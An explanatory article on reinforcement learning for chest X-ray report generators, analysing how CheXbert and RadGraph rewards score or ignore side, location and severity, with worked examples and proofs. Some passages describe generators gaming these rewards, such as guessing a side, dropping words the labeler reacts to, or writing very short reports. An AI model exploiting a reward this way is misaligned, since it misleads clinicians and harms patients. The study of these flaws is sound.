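# Finding-label rewards and the loss of side, location and severity in radiology report generation

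## What do a finding label and an attribute record, and how is a report generator trained?

A radiology report generator takes one or more medical images, most often chest X-rays, and automatically writes text that should resemble a radiologist's report. In *Automated Radiology Report Generation*, Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues (2024) link interest in these systems to workload, since 97% of UK imaging departments report that they cannot keep up with demand. They expect generators to draft reports on relatively simple examinations and to act as a second reader for inexperienced radiologists.

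Developers first train a generator to imitate existing reports. Increasingly, they then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reports and a scoring program grades them. The most common scores mainly check which findings a report mentions. A finding is an observation that the report states as present or absent. Training on these scores may do little to make the model report the side of the body, exact location and severity correctly.

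### The finding and its attributes

In the phrase "moderate right pleural effusion", the finding is the presence of a pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. "Right" gives the side, which radiologists call laterality, and "moderate" gives the severity, here roughly the amount of fluid. The phrase gives no location beyond the side, whereas "right upper lobe consolidation" also names the part of the right lung where fluid or other material has replaced the air.

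Side, location, size and severity are attributes, or details, of a finding. A finding label records only whether the finding, such as an effusion, is present, absent or uncertain. A patient with a small effusion on the left therefore gets the same label as a patient with a large one on the right.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, worked with clinicians to define what an automatic score for reports should capture. They define location as "the precise anatomical site of a lesion or abnormality" and severity as "the extent or seriousness of a finding", though they acknowledge that severity is partly subjective. They treat side as part of location, and one of their location errors changes left-sided rib fractures to right-sided ones. Size is a separate category that covers measurements in centimetres and distances, such as from a catheter tip to the point where the windpipe divides.

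Their examples show how an error in an attribute can change a patient's care even when the finding is correct. If a lung cancer report places disease at the top of both lungs when it is only at the top of the right, the staging could move from M0 (no distant spread) to M1a (spread within the chest). Clinicians might then give up surgery or focused radiotherapy, which can cure the cancer, and use drugs that treat the whole body instead. A report that describes a 3-cm mass as "very large" may suggest a tumour of 5 cm or more, which belongs to a higher stage and may look inoperable. Li and colleagues count the change from a "mildly" to a "severely" enlarged heart as clinically significant, since clinicians use the grade to judge urgency and choose between treatments.

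Li and colleagues consider it often tolerable for a report to lose the word "right" from a remark about a blunted costophrenic angle (the corner between the ribs and diaphragm), because a clinician can see the side on the image. They also accept "moderate-to-severe" in place of "severe".

These judgments are about constructed cases. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote real reports to contain one error at a time, and clinicians reviewed the results. Nobody followed patients to see what happened to them. Radiologists also disagree about how many errors in a report are clinically significant. Li and colleagues used ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists had counted the errors in generated reports, to compute how closely the counts of any two radiologists agreed. For clinically significant errors of location, the average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.42, depending on the method that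 had selected the reports, and for severity it was between 0.24 and 0.40, where 1 would be full agreement. There is a good case that attributes matter, but no firm consensus on how serious a particular error is.

### Omitted, vague and wrong

A report generator can make three kinds of attribute error, and the harm differs between them. These errors are judged against the reference report, which the radiologist wrote for the same image.

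- An omitted attribute is missing from the generated report. The radiologist wrote "moderate right pleural effusion" and the generator writes "moderate pleural effusion".
- A vague attribute is less specific than in the reference. The radiologist wrote "right upper lobe consolidation" and the generator writes "right lung consolidation".
- A wrong attribute is false. The generator writes "moderate left pleural effusion".

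When a report omits the side of a finding, the clinician has to go back to the image to find it, but a report that gives the wrong side may lead the clinician to the wrong lung. A score that counts both as the same error can't distinguish between them.

Li and colleagues divide errors differently, into omission, fabrication and inaccuracy. Their "inaccuracy" covers any inconsistent description of the same fact, so it can include both vague and wrong attributes. Their "fabrication" covers material that the reference lacks, which is especially a problem for attributes because an added attribute may be true. If the radiologist wrote only "right pleural effusion" and the generator adds "moderate", someone has to look at the image to check the addition, because the reference doesn't give the effusion's size.

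### Learning to imitate reports

Imitation needs many images paired with their reports. The largest dataset that Sloan and colleagues found for this purpose is MIMIC-CXR, which 45 of the articles in their review use. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The online documentation of MIMIC, the wider database, lists 64,588 patients for the same number of examinations. The patients came to the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, and practising radiologists wrote the reports during routine care.

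That origin affects what a generator can learn about attributes. The radiologists knew why the patient had come and could compare the new image with earlier ones. A model that receives a single image lacks this information, so it cannot know, for instance, that an effusion has grown. Identifying the side of a finding requires knowing the image's orientation. Johnson and colleagues kept orientation markings when they blacked out names and dates on the images, but they also show an example whose accompanying data give the wrong orientation.

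Most report generators have an encoder, which turns the image into numerical features, and a decoder, which turns those features into text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sloan and colleagues point out that generating reports is harder than captioning ordinary photographs because chest X-rays look very much alike, an abnormality may occupy a small part of the image, and most sentences in most reports describe normal anatomy.

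Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the reference report token by token. The training loss, in the form that Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, give for their chest X-ray model RadVLM, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}, x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

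where $x_1, \ldots, x_L$ are the tokens of the reference. Suppose that the reference reads "moderate right pleural effusion" and that the model, having seen the image and the word "moderate", gives "right" a probability of 0.5. That word adds 0.69 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the word adds only 0.11. So SFT does exert pressure on attributes, since each attribute word in the reference has its own term in the sum.

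Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies its loss to every word in the report, without distinguishing a change of side from a harmless change of phrasing. It penalizes a model that prefers "fluid in the right pleural space" to the reference wording, although the meaning is much the same. Gundersen and colleagues criticize SFT more generally for optimizing the likelihood of the next token without accounting for whether the whole report is clinically useful. They still used it to train RadVLM on more than one million image-text pairs before applying any reinforcement learning, and concluded that strong SFT remains crucial.

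### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning replaces the word-by-word comparison with a single grade, the reward, for a whole report. In outline, one round goes as follows.

1. The model receives an image and writes several different reports on it. They differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. A scoring program compares each report with the reference and gives it a number.
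3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the reports with the higher numbers become more probable and the others less so.

Gundersen and colleagues sampled eight reports per image, with 512 image-prompt pairs in each batch, and trained for 300 steps.

Their algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and this takes a good deal of memory and computing. GRPO uses the average reward of the group instead. For report $i$ in a group with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage is

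$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Take four reports on one image, with invented rewards. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation 0.224.

| Report | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
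| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

Training makes A and B more probable and C and D less so, with the strongest push on A and D. The algorithm also limits each update. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective.

Three features of the formula matter for attributes. First, when only the finished report is scored, every token in it receives the same advantage. If report A scored 0.8 for naming the right findings, the word "left" in it is reinforced as much as the words that name those findings.

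Second, the advantages depend only on reward differences within the group. If four reports have equal rewards, all their advantages are zero and the reward provides no training signal. Very small differences can still have a large effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantages where rewards vary little. Rewards of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 produce exactly the advantages in the table, although their spread is a tenth as large.

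Third, the model learns from its own reports, so training cannot reward a correct detail that never appears in them. The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* are consistent with this, at least for mathematics. Reinforcement learning made the model's most frequent answer correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct.

A further term, the KL penalty, restrains the whole process. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The training objective subtracts this distance, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, so that the model loses something by drifting away from a fixed earlier version of itself, usually the one that SFT produced. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the distance as

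$$\frac{q}{p} - \log\frac{q}{p} - 1$$

where $p$ is the probability under the current model and $q$ the probability under the earlier one. If the SFT model gave "right" a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.9, the estimate is 0.14. If the two agree, it is zero.

The penalty applies to all tokens, including those that have no bearing on the reward, and the developer sets its strength, $\beta$. The mathematics experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.04, and Gundersen and colleagues used 0.01 for chest X-rays. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations set it to zero, which removes the penalty. Training then still starts from the SFT model but no longer explicitly penalizes moving away from it.

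### Where the score comes from

The algorithm works with any scoring program that returns a number, so training can reward only what that program measures in a report. A presence-level reward depends only on which findings the report asserts or denies. An attribute reward has a term for the side, location, size or severity that the report gives for a finding. The experiments on chest X-ray reports repeatedly use two scoring programs.

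*CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) presents a language model that labels 14 observations in a radiology report. It marks 13 of them as positive, negative, uncertain or blank (not mentioned), and the fourteenth, "No Finding", as positive or blank. For "moderate right pleural effusion", the correct output is a positive label for pleural effusion, with no field for side, location or severity.

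RadGraph, from *RadGraph* (2021), marks the clinical words in a report as anatomy or observations and links them by relations. Among these relations, "located at" links an observation to a body part, and "modify" links a qualifying word to the word it qualifies. Under the definitions in *Error Correction in Radiology Reports* (2024), "moderate" in the example would modify "effusion" and "right" would modify "pleural", so the graph can include both attributes. How much they affect a score depends on how that score compares two graphs.

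## What do CheXbert and RadGraph rewards pay for?

CheXbert F1 compares two lists of findings that leave out side, location and severity. RadGraph scores compare the clinical words, so a missing or wrong side lowers the score, but the size of the drop has little to do with how much harm the error could cause.

### CheXbert F1

To compute CheXbert F1, a scoring program runs the CheXbert labeler on the generated and reference reports. It then converts the label for each of the 14 observations to 1 if positive and 0 if negative or blank, so "no pleural effusion" counts the same as a report that never mentions the pleura.

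The "uncertain" label, which covers phrases such as "possible effusion", is awkward to score. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source toolkit for scoring radiology reports, describes the comparison as one of presence and absence, and an uncertain label fits neither. A hedged phrase gets the same reward as a firm one if the program counts the label as present, and the same reward as not mentioning the finding if it counts the label as absent.

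The rest is counting. Let $G$ be the number of findings present in the generated report, $R$ the number present in the reference and $M$ the number present in both. Precision is $M/G$, recall is $M/R$, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{G + R}$$

Suppose the reference lists an effusion, atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) and an enlarged heart, while the generated report lists an effusion and edema. Then $M = 1$, $G = 2$ and $R = 3$, and the score is 0.4.

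Papers use this name for different calculations. According to the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, some count all 14 observations and others only five: atelectasis, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. A reward that used the five would be unaffected by a missed fracture or collapsed lung. Papers also differ in how they average over a test set. A micro average pools all the findings, while a macro average gives each type of finding equal weight, however rare it is.

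None of these choices makes the score depend on side, location or severity. If the reference is "moderate right pleural effusion", the generated phrases "moderate right effusion", "large left effusion" and "effusion" should all get the same positive label, so each scores 1.0. If the reference describes effusions on both sides, a generated report that mentions only the right one should also score 1.0, even though it misses the left effusion entirely.

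Some label names give a little information about anatomy or size. A pleural effusion is in the pleural space by definition, and cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart. But a mildly enlarged heart and a severely enlarged one get the same label.

Changing an attribute could still change the score if the new wording led CheXbert to mislabel the finding. Smit and colleagues tested the labeler against radiologists' labels on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports. Its F1 was 0.92 for pleural effusion but 0.66 for lung lesions. Such errors add noise to the reward without training the generator to report the correct side.

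### Three ways to compare RadGraph's output

Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) turned RadGraph into a training reward in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*. Each entity in the graph is usually a single clinical word, and its type is either anatomy or an observation that is present, uncertain or absent. The paper defines three rewards that use different amounts of the graph.

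- The entity-only reward, $\mathrm{RG_E}$, lists each entity with its type.
- The flagged reward, $\mathrm{RG_{ER}}$, adds a 1 if the entity has a relation and a 0 if it has none.
- The full-relation reward, $\mathrm{RG_{\overline{ER}}}$, lists each entity with its type, the kind of relation and the entity at the other end. An entity without a relation appears with its type alone.

Each reward is again $2M/(G+R)$, where $M$ now counts the items that appear in both lists. In the paper's worked example, "lobe" has a flag of 0 even though "right", "lower" and "opacity" all point to it, so the flag records only relations that start from an entity. The items for "moderate right pleural effusion" are as follows.

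| Word | Type | Flag | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| moderate | observation, present | 1 | modifies "effusion" |
| right | anatomy | 1 | modifies "pleural" |
| pleural | anatomy | 0 | none |
| effusion | observation, present | 1 | located at "pleural" |

The next table gives illustrative scores for several phrases against this reference, calculated from the definitions and not taken from published results. The calculation counts each word as one entity and assumes that CheXbert and RadGraph process every phrase correctly.

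| Generated phrase | Error | CheXbert F1 | Entity-only | Flagged | Full-relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moderate right pleural effusion | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| moderate pleural effusion | side omitted | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| moderate left pleural effusion | side wrong | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| pleural effusion | side and severity omitted | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
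| large left pleural effusion | side and severity wrong | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| effusion | side, severity and "pleural" omitted | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| left effusion | side wrong, severity and "pleural" omitted | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| no pleural effusion | finding denied | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

All three RadGraph rewards depend on side and severity, whereas CheXbert F1 does not. But when the reference is "moderate right pleural effusion", "moderate left pleural effusion" scores 0.75 and "pleural effusion" scores 0.67, although the shorter phrase contains nothing false. The phrase with the wrong side scores higher because the match on "moderate" outweighs the penalty for "left". If the two phrases differ only in side, the ranking is more sensible, with 0.86 for omitting the side and 0.75 for getting it wrong.

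RadGraph rewards can score a vague but true location below a wrong one. If the reference is "right upper lobe consolidation", the entity-only reward gives "right lung consolidation" 0.57 for matching two words and "right lower lobe consolidation", which names the wrong lobe, 0.75 for matching three. The full-relation reward widens the gap. In the vague phrase, "right" and "consolidation" are linked to "lung" instead of "lobe", so nothing matches and it scores 0, while the wrong lobe still scores 0.75.

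The rewards also don't measure how far a wrong term is from the right one on a scale such as size. If the reference has a "moderate" effusion, "large" and "tiny" lower the score equally. A correct detail that the radiologist left out also lowers the score. If the reference reads only "pleural effusion", a report of a "moderate right pleural effusion" scores 0.67 even if the image shows one.

### When a guess pays

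The same formula shows when a generator should add an attribute it is unsure of. Suppose that a new word has a probability $p$ of matching the reference. The expected entity-only score rises if

$$\frac{2(M + p)}{G + R + 1} > \frac{2M}{G + R}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{M}{G + R}$$

Adding a side raises the expected score if the chance of a match is above half the current score. "Moderate pleural effusion" scores 0.86, so the threshold is 0.43. When the reference names one side, guessing left or right at random has a 0.5 chance of a match and raises the expected score to 0.875. For a report that scores 0.37, roughly the average for Delbrouck and colleagues' models after training on these rewards, the threshold falls to about 0.18.

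In theory, the entity-only reward encourages a generator to guess attributes rather than omit them. But when Gundersen and colleagues trained a model with RadGraph F1 as the only reward, it wrote very short reports.

A single attribute has little effect on the score of a full report. The 50 MIMIC-CXR reports in the *RadGraph* test set contain 1,293 entities, or about 26 each. If 25 of 26 words match and the other gives the wrong side, the entity-only score is 0.96. If the side is missing, the score is 0.98. A wrong side lowers the score as much as any other substituted word, including one that a clinician would hardly notice.

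The entity-only score can also miss a dropped word when that word appears elsewhere in the report, because Delbrouck and colleagues define the entities as a set, in which a given word and type appear only once. For example, "right effusion and atelectasis" gets a perfect entity-only score against "right effusion and right atelectasis", although it omits the side of the atelectasis.

### Swapping the sides of two findings

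Suppose the radiologist wrote "right effusion with left atelectasis" and the generator writes "left effusion with right atelectasis". The generator got both sides wrong, but the two phrases contain the same four entities with the same types, so the entity-only score is 1.0. The flagged score is also 1.0, because each observation still has a relation to some anatomy.

The full-relation reward can detect the swap. RadGraph's "modify" relation joins only entities of the same kind, so "right", an anatomy entity, cannot modify "effusion", an observation. The schema instead allows "effusion" to be "located at" the word "right". The two lists are then:

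| Reference | Generated |
|---|---|
| effusion, located at "right" | effusion, located at "left" |
| atelectasis, located at "left" | atelectasis, located at "right" |
| right | right |
| left | left |

Two of the four items match, so the score drops to 0.5. Like the other figures for the swap, this is an illustrative calculation from the definitions.

Even this reward misses some swaps. Suppose the reference says "right lower lobe opacity and left lower lobe atelectasis", and the generated report exchanges "right" and "left". In Delbrouck and colleagues' worked example, "right" and "lower" modify "lobe", and "opacity" is located at "lobe". If RadGraph parses both halves of the phrase that way, the two reports would produce the same list: "right", "left" and "lower" each modify "lobe", and "opacity" and "atelectasis" are each located at "lobe". The list identifies both lobes only by the word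 "lobe", so it wouldn't record which one has the opacity, and all three rewards would give the swapped report a perfect score.

The full-relation reward also depends on RadGraph extracting relations correctly, which is harder than finding entities. On MIMIC-CXR reports, *RadGraph* gives the model an F1 of 0.94 for entities, 0.86 for "located at" and 0.80 for "modify", the relation that attaches most attribute words. On reports from Stanford's CheXpert dataset, "modify" falls to 0.71, and two radiologists who annotated those reports agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.74. The schema prescribes no single correct answer for the phrase "right greater than left pleural effusions", which gives both the sides and the relative size.

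Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that the full-relation reward is too restrictive, since a partly correct relation scores nothing. In their test on MIMIC-CXR, only 20.4% of the relations generated by the model trained on this reward matched the reference completely. For the flagged reward, which ignores the kind of relation and its target, the share was 38.7%. But the flagged reward discards the information needed to detect a swap. This is also why, in the table above, "left effusion" scores 0.33 on the flagged reward despite naming the wrong side, while "effusion" alone scores 0.

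None of the three rewards requires readable sentences. Delbrouck and colleagues warned that optimizing them alone would encourage ungrammatical strings of clinical words, so they added BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, and weighted it and the RadGraph reward at 0.495 each. The remaining 0.01 went to the word-by-word loss from supervised fine-tuning.

The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes a different version of RadGraph F1, which averages separate F1 scores for entities and relations. Under this version, "moderate left pleural effusion" scores 0.71 (the average of 0.75 and 0.67) and "pleural effusion" alone scores 0.58 (the average of 0.67 and 0.50), so naming the wrong side still scores higher than omitting side and severity. The swap of effusion and atelectasis scores 0.5, because its entity F1 is 1 and its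 relation F1 is 0.

### RadCliQ

Xu and colleagues describe RadCliQ as a linear model that combines BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1 into one score, with weights fitted to the number of errors radiologists counted in reports. A lower score is better, so Gundersen and colleagues reversed the sign to use it as a reward. Their description of RadCliQ lists only three components and leaves out BLEU.

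The main argument for RadCliQ is that it fits radiologists' error counts, but the evidence for this is mixed. Xu and colleagues had radiologists mark errors in 624 candidate reports, three for each of 208 examinations. Across all the reports, RadCliQ correlated weakly with the number of clinically significant errors, in the right direction (rank correlation 0.11 in magnitude). RadGraph's correlation was indistinguishable from zero, and higher CheXbert scores went with slightly more errors. GRPO, however, compares reports on the same image, and when Xu and colleagues compared only candidates for the same examination, RadCliQ was not among the three best scores, while BERTScore and BLEU were. The counts combine all kinds of error, so they don't show how well any score tracks side or severity.

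The four components differ in how they can register an attribute.

- BLEU counts the words and short runs of words that two texts share. Changing "right" to "left" in "moderate right pleural effusion" leaves three of the four words but only one of the three adjacent pairs. BLEU therefore registers the error, but it also penalizes harmless rephrasing.
- BERTScore represents each word as a vector that depends on its context and measures how closely the vectors in the two reports match. A changed side can lower it. Since "left" and "right" occur in much the same sentences, their vectors may be close and the penalty small.
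- CheXbert similarity depends on what the program compares. If it compares the 14 labels, attributes have no effect. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison of embeddings, the internal vectors that CheXbert computes before it assigns labels. These could change with the side or severity, but CheXbert's training only requires them to support the labels.
- RadGraph F1 registers attribute words directly, with the weaknesses described above.

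An attribute error can therefore lower at least three of RadCliQ's components. Because the linear model adds the components together, closer wording elsewhere in a report can offset naming the wrong side.

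## Why might a reward that ignores details remove them?

CheXbert F1 should give "moderate right pleural effusion" and plain "effusion" the same score, but that alone doesn't imply that training on it would remove the details. In an idealized version of training, a reward that depends only on findings leaves the wording of attributes such as side and severity exactly as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left it. If real training removes details, the cause must be some departure from that ideal, and there are several candidates.

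Some of the steps below are proved. Others are published observations, mostly from language models that solve mathematics problems. The rest are conjectures about radiology reports.

### Why the details should survive

Split a generated report into two parts. Let $z$ stand for the findings it asserts or denies, and $a$ for the wording that gives their side, location, size and severity. For a given image, the model's probability of writing the report is then

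$$\pi(z, a) = \pi(z)\,\pi(a \mid z)$$

where $\pi(a \mid z)$ is the probability of the attribute wording once the findings are fixed. An example is the chance that a report mentioning an effusion calls it "right". A presence-level reward is a function of the findings alone, $R(z)$.

Reinforcement learning moves the model's parameters along the gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction in which that reward rises fastest. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the gradient has two terms:

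$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R(z)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid z)\big]$$

The second term is the pressure on the attributes. For any fixed set of findings, $R(z)$ is a constant, and what remains is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid z)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid z) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid z) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A reward that ignores side, location and severity does not, on average, push the model toward or away from stating them, because the probabilities of all possible wordings add up to 1 whatever the model's parameters are. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity to prove that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

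Suppose a model calls an effusion "right" in 60% of its reports and "left" in 40%, and all these reports earn the same reward. Training reinforces "right" more often, but each reinforcement of the rarer "left" has a larger effect, so the two effects cancel. The same is true with GRPO's advantages, because they depend only on the findings in the group of sampled reports.

A second proof concerns the end point of training with a KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL distance from the starting model $\pi_0$. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

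$$\pi^*(z, a) \propto \pi_0(z, a)\,\exp\!\big(R/\beta\big)$$

With a presence-level reward, the factor $\exp(R(z)/\beta)$ is the same for every wording of the same findings. It therefore cancels from the relative probabilities of those wordings, so $\pi^*(a \mid z) = \pi_0(a \mid z)$.

The table gives a worked example for an image that shows an effusion on one side. The starting probabilities are invented, the reward is 1 for mentioning the effusion and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

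| Report | SFT model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| effusion, correct side | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| effusion, side omitted | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| effusion, wrong side | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| no effusion mentioned | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Training makes the model far more likely to mention the effusion, but the three wordings stay in the ratio 6:3:1. The reward also doesn't correct errors about the side, which rise from 5% of reports to 9% only because more reports mention the effusion.

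Both results are proven, so knowing that a reward ignores an attribute isn't enough to predict that the attribute will be lost. However, the proofs rest on assumptions, and a real generator violates most of them.

### The labeler reacts to wording

Both proofs assume that every wording of the same findings gets the same reward. But CheXbert is a language model that takes the whole report as input, so rewording a report can change its labels even when the findings stay the same.

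In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive CheXbert's labels are by masking 10% of the tokens in 10,000 generated reports and running CheXbert again. Masking random tokens changed the diagnosis in 16.4% of cases, and masking the tokens with the most influence on CheXbert's output changed it in 32.7%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of words for side, location or severity, because random masking will sometimes remove "effusion" or "no", which ought to change the label.

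CheXbert may label bare phrases more reliably than phrases with "trace" or "minimal", which come close to hedging, but this is a conjecture. If it does, a generator could raise its reward by dropping the word. It could also write "small" where the radiologist wrote "trace", which would replace a correct severity with a wrong one. "Large" might have the opposite effect, because it may make a positive label more likely. Researchers could easily test this by running CheXbert on pairs of sentences that differ only in the attribute word.

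Even a small effect could matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences. Suppose eight reports on one image contain the same findings, and CheXbert mislabels one because it contains the word "trace". That report gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, however small the difference in reward.

If all the reports in a group would otherwise have the same reward, a single labeling error would supply the whole training signal for that image. Such groups may be common. Rewards were identical in 35.5% of groups when Lu and colleagues sampled from their full training set.

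### Findings and details share parameters

The gradient proof assumes that training can adjust the choice of attribute separately from the choice of finding. But a neural network uses the same parameters for both, so an update intended to change one can also change the other.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove how this can happen in a simplified setting. Each possible output has one adjustable number, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. If training follows the gradient of the expected reward in infinitely small steps, the probabilities of any two outputs $i$ and $j$ change according to

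$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

where $A$ is an output's reward minus the current average reward. When two outputs have the same above-average reward, the more probable one pulls away from the other.

In the table above, reports with the correct side (0.30) and reports with no side (0.15) both start with an advantage of 0.5. The logarithm of their ratio therefore grows at a rate of 0.075, and the correct side becomes more common relative to no side, but only because the SFT model already produced it more often. In this setting, training exaggerates whatever wording habit SFT produced, so if the SFT model had usually left the side out, the same equation would favour omission.

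Sinha and colleagues also observed this kind of narrowing when they used GRPO to train a model to move around a grid with four equally good regions. The model settled almost entirely on one of them.

Their abstract overstates the case by presenting the collapse as inevitable whatever the optimization algorithm. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyse natural policy gradient, an update that multiplies each probability by an exponential of its advantage. When applied to whole outputs, this update keeps equally rewarded outputs in their original ratio, so the drift depends on how the algorithm computes its steps. GRPO on a large network matches neither idealization exactly, and any estimate of the drift's size in a report generator is conjecture.

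Word order also ties details to findings, because English usually puts the attribute first, as in "small right effusion", and the generator writes from left to right. After "There is", the word "small" commits the model to reporting a finding, while "no" commits it to denying one. A reward for correct findings therefore changes the probability of "small", even though the reward doesn't depend on size. It is unknown whether this makes the model more or less likely to give the size of the effusions it reports.

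### Chance and shrinking variety

A reward that ignores details can still shift them in individual updates, even if its average effect on them is zero, because GRPO estimates the gradient from only a few reports per image. If six of eight reports mention an effusion and four of those six happen to include "left", that update reinforces "left" more often than "right", whatever the image shows. Many of these random shifts cancel over time, but some may accumulate.

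A reward that checks only whether a finding is present gives no information about its side, location or severity, so experiments with random rewards are a useful comparison. Park and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with rewards unrelated to the answers. The models' entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread probability over possible next tokens, fell consistently in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. A KL penalty didn't remove the effect.

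Park and colleagues trace the fall in entropy to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one round of updates can usefully move a token's probability. The limit on increases lowers entropy, and the limit on decreases raises it. When both were set to the common value of 0.2, the limit on increases had the stronger effect. They prove that the limits push entropy in these directions in a simplified model that puts nearly all its probability on one token. Without clipping, random rewards have no first-order effect on entropy.

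Gundersen and colleagues used limits of 0.20 for decreases and 0.28 for increases in their chest X-ray model. According to Park and colleagues' account, the looser limit on increases should slow the loss of variety. Chance can also increase variety. In a simulation of unclipped GRPO with two options, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that meaningless rewards raised entropy when the model started with a strong enough preference for one option.

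The effect of lower entropy on reports is conjecture. A model that wrote "right" 60% of the time for some image might come to write it every time. A user who always takes the most probable wording would see no difference, since that was already "right". Details would suffer if a bare or vague wording became the most probable, or if the model came to write "right" whatever the image showed. Low variety would also make it harder to reward attributes later, because reinforcement learning can only choose among wordings that the model still produces.

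### Dividing by report length

Standard GRPO averages the update over each report's tokens, which divides the report's advantage by its length. Liu and colleagues show that this introduces a bias. Shorter reports get a stronger push upwards when their rewards are above average, and longer reports get a weaker push downwards when their rewards are below average. The gradient proof no longer holds, because the multiplier now depends on the report's wording through its length.

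Two reports with the same findings might differ only in that one has 50 tokens and the other has 52 because it adds "moderate right". With an advantage of +1, their weights are 0.0200 and 0.0192, so the bare report is reinforced about 4% more strongly. With an advantage of −1, the bare report is discouraged more strongly. The formula favours bare wording when the findings score above the group's average and fuller wording when they score below it. This bias follows from the mathematics, but its effect on attributes in a trained generator is a conjecture. Other multipliers that depend on individual words, such as the token weights that Lu and colleagues add to GRPO, can also break the cancellation.

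The published observations mostly concern answers that grow too long. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems and found that its responses kept lengthening after the gains in reward had slowed. Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, which drops the divisions by length and standard deviation, curbed this growth and made incorrect answers substantially shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives a similar account of the bias. In its experiments, a related method trained on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes the same pressure towards length when models that take images are trained on hard questions.

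Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is "not very significant" because above-average and below-average samples contribute about equally to each GRPO update. This is a good argument about average length, but correct findings could still lose words while false ones gain them, with the two shifts cancelling in the average.

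Division by length can't fully explain short reports, though. The objective Gundersen and colleagues give for their model divides by length, but reports kept their length under two of the rewards they tried and shrank by more than half under RadGraph F1.

### A weak or missing KL penalty

When the reward ignores attributes, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that depends on them. The penalty is based on the sum of two terms, one for the findings and one for the attributes given the findings. The second term is zero only when the model words attributes as the SFT model did, so the penalty favors restoring lost details.

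With $\beta = 0$, that pull disappears. Every policy that always earns the highest reward for findings is then equally good under the objective, whether it states the side of every effusion or of none. It follows that if details disappear for any of the reasons above, nothing in the objective would restore them.

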